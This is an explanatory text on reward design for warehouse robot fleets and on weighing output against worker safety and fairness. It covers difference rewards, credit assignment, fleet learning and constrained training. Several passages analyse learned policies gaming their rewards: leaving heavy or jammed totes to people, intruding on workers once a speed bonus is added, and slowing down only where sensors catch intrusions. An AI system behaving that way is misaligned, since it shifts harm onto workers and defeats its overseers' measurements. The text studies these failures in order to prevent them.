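Most warehouses that use robots have several, and the robots get in each other's way. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a robot's reward should depend on its own output or the team's, and whether the robots should learn from one another's attempts. These are separate choices, because robots can share data without sharing a reward.

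### What a third robot adds

Suppose two tote robots work in the same aisle and deliver 50 totes an hour each. The company adds a third, the aisle becomes crowded, and each robot now delivers 35, for a total of 105. The third robot delivers 35 totes an hour, but the other two together deliver 30 fewer than before, so the company gains only 5.

A *difference reward* pays the robot for that gain:

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

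Here G is the team's result, z is what all the robots did, and z₋ᵢ is the same hour without robot i. For the third robot, D is 105 − 100 = 5. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this kind of reward around 2000.

To see how the choice of reward affects behaviour, suppose the third robot could also take a longer route through an empty aisle. It would then deliver only 20 totes an hour, but the other two would each go back to delivering 50.

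| Reward for the third robot | Crowded aisle | Empty aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Its own deliveries | 35 | 20 |
| The team's deliveries | 105 | 120 |
| Difference reward | 5 | 20 |

A robot rewarded for its own deliveries learns to use the crowded aisle. The team total, G, and the difference reward, D, are both 15 totes higher when it uses the empty one. G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what robot i does, so any change in the robot's behaviour changes D and G by the same amount.

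The difference reward is useful because it is less noisy. Suppose another 20 robots work elsewhere in the warehouse, and their combined output varies by 40 totes from hour to hour. That variation easily hides the 15 totes that depend on the third robot's route. The difference reward subtracts the other robots' output in the same hour, so most of the variation cancels out.

Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's output. The three robots in the crowded aisle delivered 105 totes, but each has a difference reward of 5, for a total of 15. If adding a fourth robot reduced each robot's deliveries to 25 totes, the team would deliver 100 and each robot would have a difference reward of −5. The company should then remove one robot, which would make the other three robots' rewards positive again.

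### Estimating a result that never happened

Nobody observes G(z₋ᵢ), because the robot was there. Engineers can estimate it in several ways:

- They can rerun the hour in a simulator with the same orders and one robot fewer. The answer is only as good as the simulator's model of congestion.
- They can replace the robot's action with a harmless default, such as parking in the charging bay. This helps when removing the robot would leave a half-finished job behind. The reward then measures what the robot adds compared with parking.
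- They can train a model to predict the team's output from the robots' positions and jobs, then delete one robot from the input. If all the data comes from hours with three robots, the prediction for two may be badly wrong.
- They can take the robot off the floor for randomly chosen hours. If hourly output has a standard deviation of 10 totes, they need about 32 hours with the robot and 32 without it before a difference of 5 is twice its standard error.

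The hours in the last method must be chosen at random. If the robot normally charges when there are few orders, a simple comparison gives it credit for the higher demand at other times. The method also produces only one average per robot, which is enough to decide how many robots to buy but not to identify which of a robot's turns caused a jam, so training needs a simulator or a model.

### Dividing credit during training

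Other methods learn each robot's share of the credit from the team's result. *Value decomposition* gives each robot its own value function and trains them so that their sum predicts the team's return:

Q_total(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Here oᵢ is what robot i observes and aᵢ is its action. After training, each robot picks the action that maximizes its own value, and together these choices maximize the sum. A more flexible version called QMIX can combine the values in other ways using a neural network, as long as raising one robot's value never lowers the total.

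Both versions can fail when robots crowd each other. Suppose two robots choose between a short and a long route at the same moment. The team delivers 70 totes if both take the short route, 80 if both take the long one and 90 if they split up. If the data contains all four combinations equally often, the team averages 85 totes when a given robot takes the long route and 80 when it takes the short one. The best-fitting sum therefore favors the long route for both robots, and the team delivers 80. QMIX can't represent these totals correctly either, because each robot's better route depends on the other's choice. The problem disappears if the robots choose in turn and the second can observe the first one's choice.

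A *counterfactual baseline*, used in a method called COMA, can handle this kind of dependence. During training, a central value function Q estimates the team's return from everyone's actions together. The method then compares a robot's action with the average of what that robot might have done, while holding the other robots' actions fixed:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′ | o_i) × Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum covers every action a′ that robot i could take, each weighted by how often its policy π_i would choose it. If the third robot takes each aisle half the time, the baseline is (105 + 120)/2 = 112.5. The crowded aisle then has an advantage of −7.5 and the empty one +7.5. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise, and it doesn't change the average direction of learning because the baseline is the same whichever aisle the robot takes.

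### Order picking with robots and people

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) combines individual and team rewards. The researchers came from the University of Edinburgh and Dematic, which builds warehouse systems. In their main simulation, robots carry orders through the aisles, and human pickers walk to meet them and load the items. The learned policies set destinations for both the robots and the pickers.

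Each simulated picker earns 0.1 for loading an item. A robot earns 0.1 for receiving an item and 0.1 for delivering the order, and both lose 0.01 at every time step. A separate "manager" policy assigns each of them a zone and earns the sum of their rewards. The table shows picks per hour for one version of this system and for the better of two standard industry rules:

| Warehouse | Pickers | Robots | Industry rule | Learned policies |
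|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 8 | 901 | 1,028 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 1,098 | 1,242 |
| Large | 8 | 16 | 1,230 | 1,371 |
| Two linked halls | 4 | 16 | 677 | 804 |

The gains range from 11% to 19%. Krnjaic and colleagues didn't compare individual rewards with team rewards, so the gains don't show which is better. In the small warehouse, a version without the manager did slightly better still, at 1,053 picks an hour.

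The extra output also means more work for the human pickers. In the linked halls, each picker goes from 169 picks an hour to 201, and nothing in the reward limits that pace. Krnjaic and colleagues suggest adding travel distance and energy use as objectives in future work, partly because they affect employee welfare.

### Crowding and free-riding

Rewarding each robot for its own output leads to crowding. Engineers can detect it by grouping the logs by the number of robots on the floor, but not from individual delivery counts, because all three tote robots fall to 35 together and none stands out. One robot makes 50 deliveries, two make 100 and three make 105, so the third adds almost nothing. Engineers can then locate the jam by mapping where robots stand still.

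Crowding can get much worse than that. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) simulated warehouses with 50 human workers and 10 to 100 robots. Each robot had to stand still for ten seconds while a person loaded or unloaded it, and in a narrow aisle it blocked everything behind it. In the smallest layout, some established planning programs did far worse with more than 60 robots. With 100, they completed at most a tenth of the jobs they had completed at their peak. The programs often failed to find new routes within one second, and every robot had to wait when that happened.

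In *CARVS*, robots that always took the nearest job stayed close to the drop-off point and blocked it. Li and colleagues' solution, which doesn't use rewards or learning, was to give each empty robot a random first job, then the nearest ones after that. With 100 robots in the largest layout, this raised the number of completed jobs by at least 10%. Checking in advance that robots could reach their goals at least doubled the number.

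A learned policy can also help the planner. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide which robots plan their paths first. In simulation, the system had the highest total throughput of the methods compared because it prioritized robots stuck in traffic and routed other robots around the congestion.

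Li and colleagues count only collisions between robots and assume that the simulated people avoid the robots. Their results therefore don't reflect how often people have to step aside. A company that copies the method should also log how often robots make people wait.

Team rewards have the opposite weakness, *free-riding*. Suppose ten robots equally split a team reward of one point per delivery, and each loses 10 points for every hour it works, to account for battery wear. A robot that works for an hour adds 50 deliveries, but its share rises by only 5 points, so it earns more by parking. With a difference reward, it would earn 50 − 10 = 40 points for working.

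In the logs, a free-riding robot has long idle times and few deliveries but a reward as high as the other robots'. Engineers can't identify one by delivery count alone, because a robot with few deliveries may be helping in other ways, such as clearing empty totes out of the aisle. To check, they can switch the robot off for randomly chosen hours. If the team's output hardly changes, the robot was contributing little.

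### Hard jobs left to people

A reward per tote also favors quick jobs over slow ones. If an easy tote takes 30 seconds and a jammed one takes 90, a robot can earn 120 points an hour from easy totes and only 40 from jammed ones. It will learn to leave the jammed ones for another robot or a person.

A team reward doesn't stop a robot from leaving a jammed tote for a picker if the total includes totes that people carry. The total is the same whoever moves the tote, and leaving it frees the robot to do something else. The difference reward has the same problem. To fix it, engineers have to subtract a penalty for people's time from the team reward, G.

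*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, simulates consolidation, in which people and robots empty half-full totes into others to free up space. For each tote, a learned policy decides whether to use it and whether to send it to a human station, which can handle every item, or a robot station, which can handle only some.

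| | Trained for output only | Trained with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 61.8 | 20.5 |
| Spare capacity at human stations | −563 | +83 |
| Spare capacity at robot stations | +744 | +258 |

A station type's spare capacity is the limit on its queues minus their actual length, on the study's own scale. The output-only policy overloaded the people while the robot stations had plenty of spare capacity. The simulation probably contributed to this, because it sets a robot's chance of emptying a tote at one divided by the number of items in it. A robot has only a 10% chance of emptying a tote with ten items.

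Output fell by two-thirds when Sengupta and colleagues added the limits. Not all of that loss came from protecting people, because the limits also covered the mix of totes. The output of 61.8 before the limits was also unrealistic, because it relied on people handling far more totes than their stations had capacity for.

On a real floor, the robots' own statistics improve as they leave more hard jobs to people. Engineers should therefore compare the jobs that robots and people finish by weight, age and number of items. If robots deliver more totes an hour while the share of heavy totes that people carry rises from 30% to 70%, part of the improvement comes from robots leaving heavy totes to people. A growing number of jobs that several robots have passed over is another sign of this.

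### One policy for a whole fleet

Wang and colleagues trained one policy on the pooled attempts of their 16 robots, but each attempt earned its own reward. Four robots restocked groceries, three made tea, three made juice, three made cocktails and three packed shoes. In four hours, the robots collected about 60 robot-hours of data, including human interventions. The learning program sent out a new version of the policy every 50 training steps.

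The pooled data is very mixed, and a single average can hide a method that rarely appears but works reliably. The system therefore learns a distribution of values for each situation. It trains towards a chosen point in that distribution, and picks a lower, more cautious point when the values are widely spread. On the long jobs, the final score was 0.91 with this approach and 0.78 when the system learned a single value.

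| Training method | Grocery tasks | Long jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues, with live fleet data | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The 95% average over all eight tasks combines two kinds of score. The grocery score is a success rate, but the score for long jobs is an average over steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try. A robot could score well on making tea without ever serving it, so the average isn't the share of jobs that the robots completed. Still, live data clearly helped on the long jobs. The experiment doesn't show how much the size of the fleet mattered, because Wang and colleagues didn't repeat it with fewer robots. They also say that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

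These robots worked at separate stations, so one robot's success didn't affect another's. Tote robots on a shared floor would affect one another's success. If each is rewarded for its own deliveries and they all share a policy, they will all learn to prefer the short aisle at the same time.

Identical policies can also cause jams directly. In a second simulation by Krnjaic and colleagues, in which robots bring goods to stationary people, robots with separate policies reached 80 picks an hour in the larger warehouse, while robots that shared a policy with others of their type reached 72. The researchers attribute the difference to frequent collisions and deadlocks. When the manager spread the robots with shared policies over different zones, they reached 85. So robots can share a policy on a crowded floor if something else gives them different goals.

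### Choosing which successes to copy

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with 96 robots, calls its approach Collective Experience Learning. After the initial training by people, the robots' own successes provide the examples:

1. The robots run the shared policy, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Successes go into a shared store.
2. The system describes each moment by a list of numbers, based on the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Similar moments have similar numbers.
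3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the stored successes for stretches that look similar and unfold in the same order.
4. It keeps the ten best matches, adds a second before and after each one, and gives those actions more weight in training.
5. The policy learns to imitate the stored successes, and the robots receive the new version.

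Suppose a tote robot drops a tote after an off-centre grip. The search may find a case where another robot had the same bad grip but succeeded by setting the tote down and trying again. The failure shows that the policy needs help with off-centre grips, and it can learn by copying what the second robot did.

The weight of an action changes after each failure that produces a match:

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the action inside the matched stretch

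If all actions start with a weight of 1, an action that falls completely inside the matches for five failures in a row ends up with a weight of 4.46. An action that matches none of them falls to 0.53, so training uses the matched action about 8.5 times as often.

This isn't reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. The system has no value function or advantages, and it doesn't train the policy to avoid the actions that led to failure. It uses the outcome only to choose what to imitate. But the two approaches are closely related. With a reward of 1 or 0, a basic reinforcement learning update multiplies each attempt's influence by its reward, so failures drop out:

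∇J = P(success) × average of ∇ log π(attempt) over the successes

J is the success rate, and ∇ marks the direction in which to change the parameters. Copying all successes equally therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning if the successes come from the current policy. In practice, the store also contains successes from earlier policies.

For phone packaging, the robots put five items into a box and close it, which takes two to three minutes. The researchers ran the same 120-trial test on new robots as they did for RECAP:

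| Policy | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | 95 (79.2%) |
| 16 robots, all successes weighted equally | 77 (64.2%) |
| 16 robots, with the search | 104 (86.7%) |
| 96 robots, with the search | 118 (98.3%) |

The robots got worse with equal weights, so the choice of successes matters a great deal. Removing the added second before and after each match also lowered success, to 57.5%. Fleets of eight robots ended up below their starting level on phone packaging and stool assembly, possibly because they had too few successes to match their failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more varied robots from that of more attempts.

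The method spares skilled operators from correcting the robots, but people still have to label each attempt, reset the scene afterwards and watch for danger. In one working day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. On average, only 65 robots were carrying out an attempt at any moment.

### A wrong label that reaches every robot

When robots share a policy, a labelling mistake at one station can change the behaviour of all of them. Suppose 16 robots make 100 attempts each and each robot succeeds in 60, but a faulty barcode reader at one station records all 100 attempts as successes. The shared data then contains 1,000 recorded successes, of which 40 (4%) are false, and all 16 robots learn from them.

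The search in Collective Experience Learning could increase the effect of mislabelled failures. A mislabelled failure closely resembles other failures of the same kind, so it is likely to be among their best matches. If 2% of the stored actions came from mislabelled failures, and training used them 8.5 times as often as the rest, they would make up about 15% of the actions the policy copies. The study didn't test this, but engineers could by deliberately mislabelling a few attempts in simulation.

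Engineers can easily find the faulty reader by looking at each station separately, because its station has a success rate of 100% while the others are at 60%. A mistake in the labelling instructions affects every station equally, so engineers also need an independent check, such as the packers' damage reports. Very short attempts labelled as successes are another warning sign. In the 96-robot run, one robot's median attempt lasted only 0.6 minutes, probably because it often failed early. If an attempt that short is labelled as a success, someone should watch the video.

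Robots in the same run also contributed unequally, making between 45 and 222 attempts each. A labelling fault at the busiest station would therefore put about five times as many bad records into the store as one at the quietest.

To trace a mistake, the company needs to know which robot, which person or sensor, and which policy version each record came from. The 96-robot system labels its requests and replies with the robot's station and the policy version. It also discards actions that arrive after a robot's control program has restarted. Otherwise it could pair one program's actions with another's camera images, and training would continue without an error message.

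A company can also keep a few robots on the old policy for a day. If only the updated robots start to leave totes on their sides, the new training data is the likely cause. To undo the damage, engineers have to go back to a version of the policy from before the mistake and train it again without the bad records, because deleting those records doesn't remove their effect on the policy's parameters. Engineers therefore need to keep old versions of the policy as well as old data.

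## Weighing output against human values

A robot that delivers every tote on time can still crowd the people in its aisle, keep them waiting and leave them the heavy work. To train it to avoid these harms, engineers have to measure each one and decide how much output the company should give up to prevent it.

### Turning values into measurements

A training algorithm can't use a word like "fairness", so engineers have to choose something that a sensor or a program can count. These are possible choices for the tote robot:

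| Value | What to count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Times the robot comes within a metre of a person at more than half a metre per second | People who jump aside in time; how heavy the load is |
| Consideration | Seconds people stand still because the robot is in their way | People who take a longer route or hurry to get past first |
| Fairness | Difference between the most and the fewest heavy totes any worker lifts in a shift | Whether everyone lifts too many; differences in strength and health |
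| Privacy | Images of recognisable people still in storage after a day | Live viewing; how embarrassing an image is |

Each of these counts can improve while the robot's conduct gets worse. If the robot drives straight at people and they always get out of the way, the safety count stays at zero. Engineers could also count how often people near the robot suddenly change direction, although people sometimes do this for reasons unrelated to the robot.

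Total waiting time doesn't show how the waiting is shared. Sixty people who each wait two seconds lose as much time as one person who waits two minutes, but the long wait is much more likely to be a problem. A company could leave the first five seconds of each wait out of the total.

The fairness measure has the opposite weakness, because it can improve when workers lift more. Suppose three workers lift 10, 20 and 30 heavy totes in a shift, a difference of 20 between the highest and the lowest. If the robot leaves more heavy totes for the first two until all three lift 30, the difference falls to zero but the total rises from 60 to 90. The measure therefore also needs a limit on the total.

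Privacy probably doesn't belong in the reward. The number of stored images depends much more on the company's software than on how the robot moves, and a program that deletes them every night is more reliable than a habit trained into the robot. But deletion can conflict with safety, because a reviewer needs the images to learn why someone pressed the stop button.

### How large a penalty has to be

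Suppose the tote robot has to pass a person in an aisle. At full speed, it takes 20 seconds to get through and enters the person's space, which counts as one intrusion. If it slows down, it takes 26 seconds and doesn't intrude. The reward is −1 per second, minus a penalty P for each intrusion the sensors detect.

| | Return at full speed | Return when slowing down | The robot slows down if |
|---|---|---|---|
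| Basic case | −20 − P | −26 | P is above 6 |
| With a bonus of 10 for finishing within 22 seconds | −10 − P | −26 | P is above 16 |
| No bonus, but sensors catch only half the intrusions | −20 − P/2 | −26 | P is above 12 |

With a penalty of 8, the robot slows down. If a manager later adds the bonus, the next round of training will teach the robot to speed past people, even though the penalty is unchanged. Whoever changes the reward for output should therefore recheck every penalty for bad conduct.

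Raising the penalty above 12 makes up for weak sensors only if they miss intrusions at random. Suppose they detect 90% of intrusions near the packing station and 10% behind the racks, and the robot makes equally many trips through both areas. They still detect half on average, but with a penalty of 13, an intrusion loses the robot an average of 11.7 points near the station and only 1.3 behind the racks. The robot can tell where it is from its cameras, so it can learn to slow down only near the station. Making it slow down behind the racks would require a penalty above 60. A single false alarm would then take away as many points as a minute's delay, so adding another sensor is a better solution.

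### Penalties from trial and error, and from models

Designers usually set such numbers by hand. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite research on self-driving vehicles in which collision penalties range from −10 to −1,000. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed an average of four attempts to design a good reward for a 16-square grid.

Their alternative, *modelled ethics*, takes the reward values from a mathematical model that specialists in the field already use. They tested it on simulated drones that had to cross a 20-by-20 grid. One drone dropped emergency aid after a disaster, another flew over a game reserve without scaring the animals, and a third took a defibrillator to a patient with cardiac arrest. Each setting had five grids, and on each grid the researchers compared one modelled reward with five hand-set ones, for 90 experiments in total.

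For the defibrillator, the model was a formula for the patient's expected chance of survival after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

The chance falls from 55% after one minute to 37% after two, but only from about 15% after nine minutes to 14% after ten. A fixed penalty per minute would treat the second minute and the tenth the same.

The modelled reward worked best in the game reserve, where the drone disturbed no wildlife on any of the five grids. Drones with hand-set rewards often disturbed wildlife, even though those rewards penalised it. In the disaster setting, the drone with the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average for hand-set rewards on four of the five grids, but on some grids the best hand-set reward did better. In the defibrillator setting, the best hand-set rewards did as well as the modelled one. A simple penalty for each step was enough, probably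 because the shortest route is best under either reward.

The comparison favours the models because Rigley and colleagues judged the flights largely by the formulas they had used as rewards. A single programmer also wrote all the hand-set rewards. Using the models still requires value judgements. In the disaster setting, the researchers multiplied predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, assuming that all three are equally important.

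For the tote robot, engineers could make the penalty proportional to kinetic energy, which quadruples when the speed doubles. This would reflect the risk of injury better than a flat penalty per intrusion. But someone would still have to decide how many seconds of delay should count as much as a unit of energy, and the penalty would not account for fright.

### Calculating the smallest weight that works

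In a small enough problem, a program can work out how large the penalty has to be. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, call this step *ethical embedding*. They define a moral value as a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action, together with a function that rates actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in favour). This gives them two rewards in addition to R₀, the ordinary reward for output:

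- R_N is −1 for each norm that the action breaks, and otherwise 0.
- R_E is the action's rating if that is positive, and otherwise 0.

An *ethical policy* never breaks a norm and collects as much R_E as any policy can. An *ethical-optimal policy* is one that also has the highest output among the ethical policies. The robot trains on a single reward:

R = R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight w for which only ethical-optimal policies get the highest return. They want the smallest one so that they change the original task as little as possible.

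In their example, an agent on its way across a grid finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It earns 20 for reaching its destination and −1 at every other step. Hitting the other agent breaks a norm, and using the bin has a rating of 1. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Return for output | Return for ethics | Best when w is |
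|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find every policy that is the best one for at least one positive weight. On a chart with output on one axis and ethics on the other, these policies form the outer edge of all possible results, called the *convex hull*.
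2. From this set, take the policy with the highest return for ethics and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which the two have the same total. Here 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w is 7.

As the weight rises, the policies on the hull become best in order of their ethical return. The runner-up is therefore the last to be best before the ethical policy, so the program can ignore the others. With a weight of 7.1, a simple learning algorithm settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 attempts.

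For the tote robot, running at full speed returns −20 for output and −1 for ethics, while slowing down returns −26 and 0. As before, the method gives ethics a weight of 6, or 16 with the bonus. The method can automate the check that a manager might forget, but someone still has to run it after every change to the reward.

The weight also depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents an earlier version of the example, with ethical rewards ten times as large and a weight of 0.7. One passage of the 2022 paper still gives the weight as 0.71. Anyone who used that weight with the 2022 paper's smaller rewards would train an agent that throws rubbish at people.

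### When the guarantee holds

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists under certain conditions. One condition is that at least one policy is ethical in their sense, which may be impossible in a warehouse. If people sometimes step in front of a moving robot, no policy that delivers totes can guarantee zero intrusions. Engineers would have to write a narrower norm, such as one that prohibits only driving towards a person at full speed.

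The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions. The grid meets this condition, but a program couldn't list every situation a VLA's cameras might capture. Engineers could calculate a weight for a simplified model of the aisle and use it as a starting point, but the guarantee would apply only to that simplified model.

The robot also has to learn the best policy, even when another scores almost as well. With a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the runner-up 2.282, a difference of about half a percent. Training on real attempts is much less precise than that, so a practical weight needs a wide margin.

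Rewarding praiseworthy actions can also lead a robot to create occasions for them. If the tote robot earned a point each time it gave way, the "ethical" policy would be to seek out as many people as possible and give way to them, just as a bonus for gripping a tote can lead it to grip the tote again and again. Penalising the robot for failing to give way is safer. The method also covers only norms that don't contradict each other, so a weight alone can't handle rules with conflicts or exceptions.

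### Setting a limit instead of a price

Engineers can also decide how many intrusions are acceptable and let the algorithm find the penalty. The problem then becomes:

maximise the expected return for output, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Here the cost is the number of intrusions per tote and d is the budget, say 0.1. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. A common way to solve it is to train the robot on its output reward minus λ times the cost, and to adjust λ, the *multiplier*, after each round:

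λ becomes max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − budget))

The setting η determines how quickly λ changes, and the "max" prevents it from becoming negative, which would reward the robot for intruding.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 1. The robot drives at full speed and intrudes on every trip, so the measured cost is 1 and λ rises by 0.9 a round. After seven rounds λ is 6.3, and the robot starts slowing down. The measured cost drops to 0, and λ falls by 0.1 a round until it is below 6 and the robot speeds up again. In the long run, the robot drives at full speed in one round out of ten. An engineer who stopped training during one of those full-speed rounds would deploy a robot that always intrudes. With a smaller η and more gradual training, λ stays close to 6 and the policy can learn a mixture of the two speeds.

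The best policy under this limit intrudes on one tote in ten, the most allowed, because each intrusion saves six seconds. The average time per tote is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 26 = 25.4 seconds. Over 1,000 totes the robot intrudes 100 times, so a company shouldn't choose a limit of 0.1 just because the number looks small.

An average also doesn't show who bears the intrusions. If slowing down takes longest in the aisle where Carla works, the robot saves the most time by using its allowance there, and she could bear nearly all 100 intrusions. Separate limits for each aisle or shift would prevent that.

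### Giving values strict priority

A strict priority compares policies by their intrusions first and by output only if they are equal. No bonus can then persuade the robot to drive at full speed past a person. Here is how the three approaches handle the aisle:

| | Fixed penalty of 8 | Limit of 0.1 per tote | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 26 seconds, no intrusions | 25.4 seconds, 1 in 10 trips | 26 seconds, no intrusions |
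| With the bonus of 10 | 20 seconds, every trip | 25.4 seconds, 1 in 10 trips | 26 seconds, no intrusions |
| No bonus, sensors randomly miss half | 20 seconds, every trip | 24.8 seconds, 1 in 5 trips | 26 seconds, no intrusions |

When a bonus makes intrusions more rewarding, the multiplier rises automatically to about 16 and the limit still holds. With weak sensors, however, only the detected intrusions stay within the limit, and the true number is twice as high. Strict priority still works when sensors miss intrusions at random, because even an occasional detection outweighs any amount of time saved, but it doesn't help where the sensors detect nothing.

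The weakness of strict priority is that it allows any loss of output for the smallest improvement in conduct. If one policy causes 10 intrusions in 10,000 trips and another causes 9 but takes ten times as long, the slower one ranks higher. A policy that never lets the robot leave its charging bay ranks above both, because it causes no intrusions. Engineers therefore usually set a threshold for misconduct and rank the policies that fall below it by output.

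Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested a rule of this kind that applies to each attempt separately. In the survival game Craftax, an agent can get food by killing harmless animals or by farming, and each killing counts as a violation. Leaving out some smoothing, the score of an attempt is:

score = (output if there are at most k violations, otherwise 0) − ρ × violations

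An attempt that exceeds the budget loses the credit for its output, and good behaviour in other attempts can't make up for this. The small penalty ρ for each violation gives the agent a reason to avoid further violations even after it has exceeded the budget.

With no ethical training, the agent had an average game score of 37.1 and killed an animal in 95% of attempts. Singh and colleagues compared three ways of restraining it at roughly the same game score, with about 2,400 attempts for each:

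| Method | Game score | Attempts with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one killing per attempt | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed weight led to far more bad attempts, although the agent's score was also slightly higher. The difference between the other two methods is small, at about 10 attempts compared with 31. On a second task, where the violation was cutting too much wood, the difference was much larger. With the per-attempt budget, 10% of attempts had more than one violation, compared with 55% with the limit on the average. That result is less reliable because one training run collapsed and each setting had only three. Still, both tasks suggest that limiting the average doesn't rule out bad attempts.

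If the agent has a per-attempt budget for killing animals, it will use it. With a budget of one, it killed an animal in roughly half of all attempts. Raising the budget to four didn't increase the game score, but the average number of killings in the worst tenth of attempts rose to 2.10. A company should therefore try the smaller budget first. The strictest settings resulted in almost no killings and reduced the score by about 16% with every method.

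For the tote robot, an attempt in this sense could be a whole shift. The policy's input would need to include a running count of intrusions, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left. The formula also works only if output is positive. With a reward of −1 per second, a shift ends with a large negative return, and exceeding the budget would replace it with 0. The robot would then get a higher return by exceeding the budget, so engineers would have to reward it for each delivery instead of penalizing it for each second.

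### What other researchers have tried

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning and describes three trends: adding ethics as a further objective, treating it as a constraint, and training several agents to maximise the benefit to their group. Of the 44 entries in its table of methods, 13 are multi-objective and 3 are constrained or safe reinforcement learning, together a minority. Another 14 use ordinary reinforcement learning, and 7 infer a reward from people's behaviour.

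Vishwanath and colleagues argue that researchers should now accept that multi-objective and constrained learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and should work on how to express ethics in those terms. But it is hard to tell which approach works best, because few research teams shared test settings and most compared their system with one that had no ethics. Many of the examples are also small grids with forbidden squares.

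Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to judging ethics by rule checks or a single score. They want to train habits that hold up when incentives change, and to test for them by changing the incentives. The passing example shows why this would be useful, since a bonus of 10 was enough to undo the robot's good conduct. They also propose keeping a policy close to a reference policy with good habits, which engineers can update as norms change. This could slow the damage from a badly designed bonus, but their paper is a research plan and doesn't show that the habits would last.

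### Constrained training of large robot models

Researchers have also applied constraints to VLAs. Borong Zhang and colleagues presented a method called SafeVLA at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, according to SafeVLAEval's *safety-chores*, an online repository that cites their paper. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it as a constrained problem with a separate budget for each kind of safety cost:

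maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost j ≤ d_j for every j from 1 to m

A tote robot could have one budget for intrusions and another for collisions with racks. Separate budgets stop it from making up for more of one with fewer of the other, which a single total would allow.

Besides the constraint, SafeVLA specifies which events count as unsafe, deliberately creates situations that provoke them, turns the events into costs, and tests the policy in several scenarios. The provoked situations are important because a multiplier responds only to harm that occurs during training. If no simulated worker ever steps out from behind a rack, the measured cost stays at zero and the robot doesn't learn to slow down at corners.

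*VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training because it makes safety a soft objective. The robot learns to cause less harm on average, but nothing checks its movements against a physical boundary while it works. This is a good reason to add limits outside the policy, but the training is still worth keeping because a robot that rarely approaches the boundary will trigger fewer stops.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that multipliers often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. During training, it replaces them with an estimate of whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Suppose the tote robot approaches a blind corner at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If the corner is half a metre away, the robot is already in danger of hitting someone around it, even though it hasn't intruded on anyone yet.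 *ShieldVLA* trains a network to recognise such states from camera images. The policy learns to earn more reward in safe states and to get back to safety near unsafe ones. A bonus for speed therefore shouldn't affect what the policy learns near the corner, as long as the network recognises the danger.

Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tests, *ShieldVLA* reports a total safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. This suggests that safety and output don't always conflict, perhaps because an accident can also ruin the task. But the method's own developers made the comparison, and their method still incurs some safety cost.

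*SafeDojo* (2026) aims to make training less dangerous by using a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a series of movements. It estimates future safety costs from the predicted video, so the robot can learn from predicted collisions rather than real ones. However, the robot can learn only from dangers that the world model predicts. A model trained on quiet aisles may never predict a worker stepping into the aisle.

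*ShieldVLA* also avoids labelling by hand, using a vision-language model to score the safety of each scene against written criteria. This could make it much cheaper to measure consideration as well as safety, but the model might make the same kinds of mistakes as the reward models that confused one drawer with another. Before training on the model's scores, a company should compare them with near misses that its own workers have labelled.

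## Teaching rules with exceptions, conflicts and changes

A fixed penalty works well for conduct that is always wrong, but most workplace rules are more complicated. Suppose a marked walkway runs alongside the tote robot's aisle, and the company has these rules:

- The robot must stay out of the walkway when a person is there.
- It may enter anyway to make way for a forklift.
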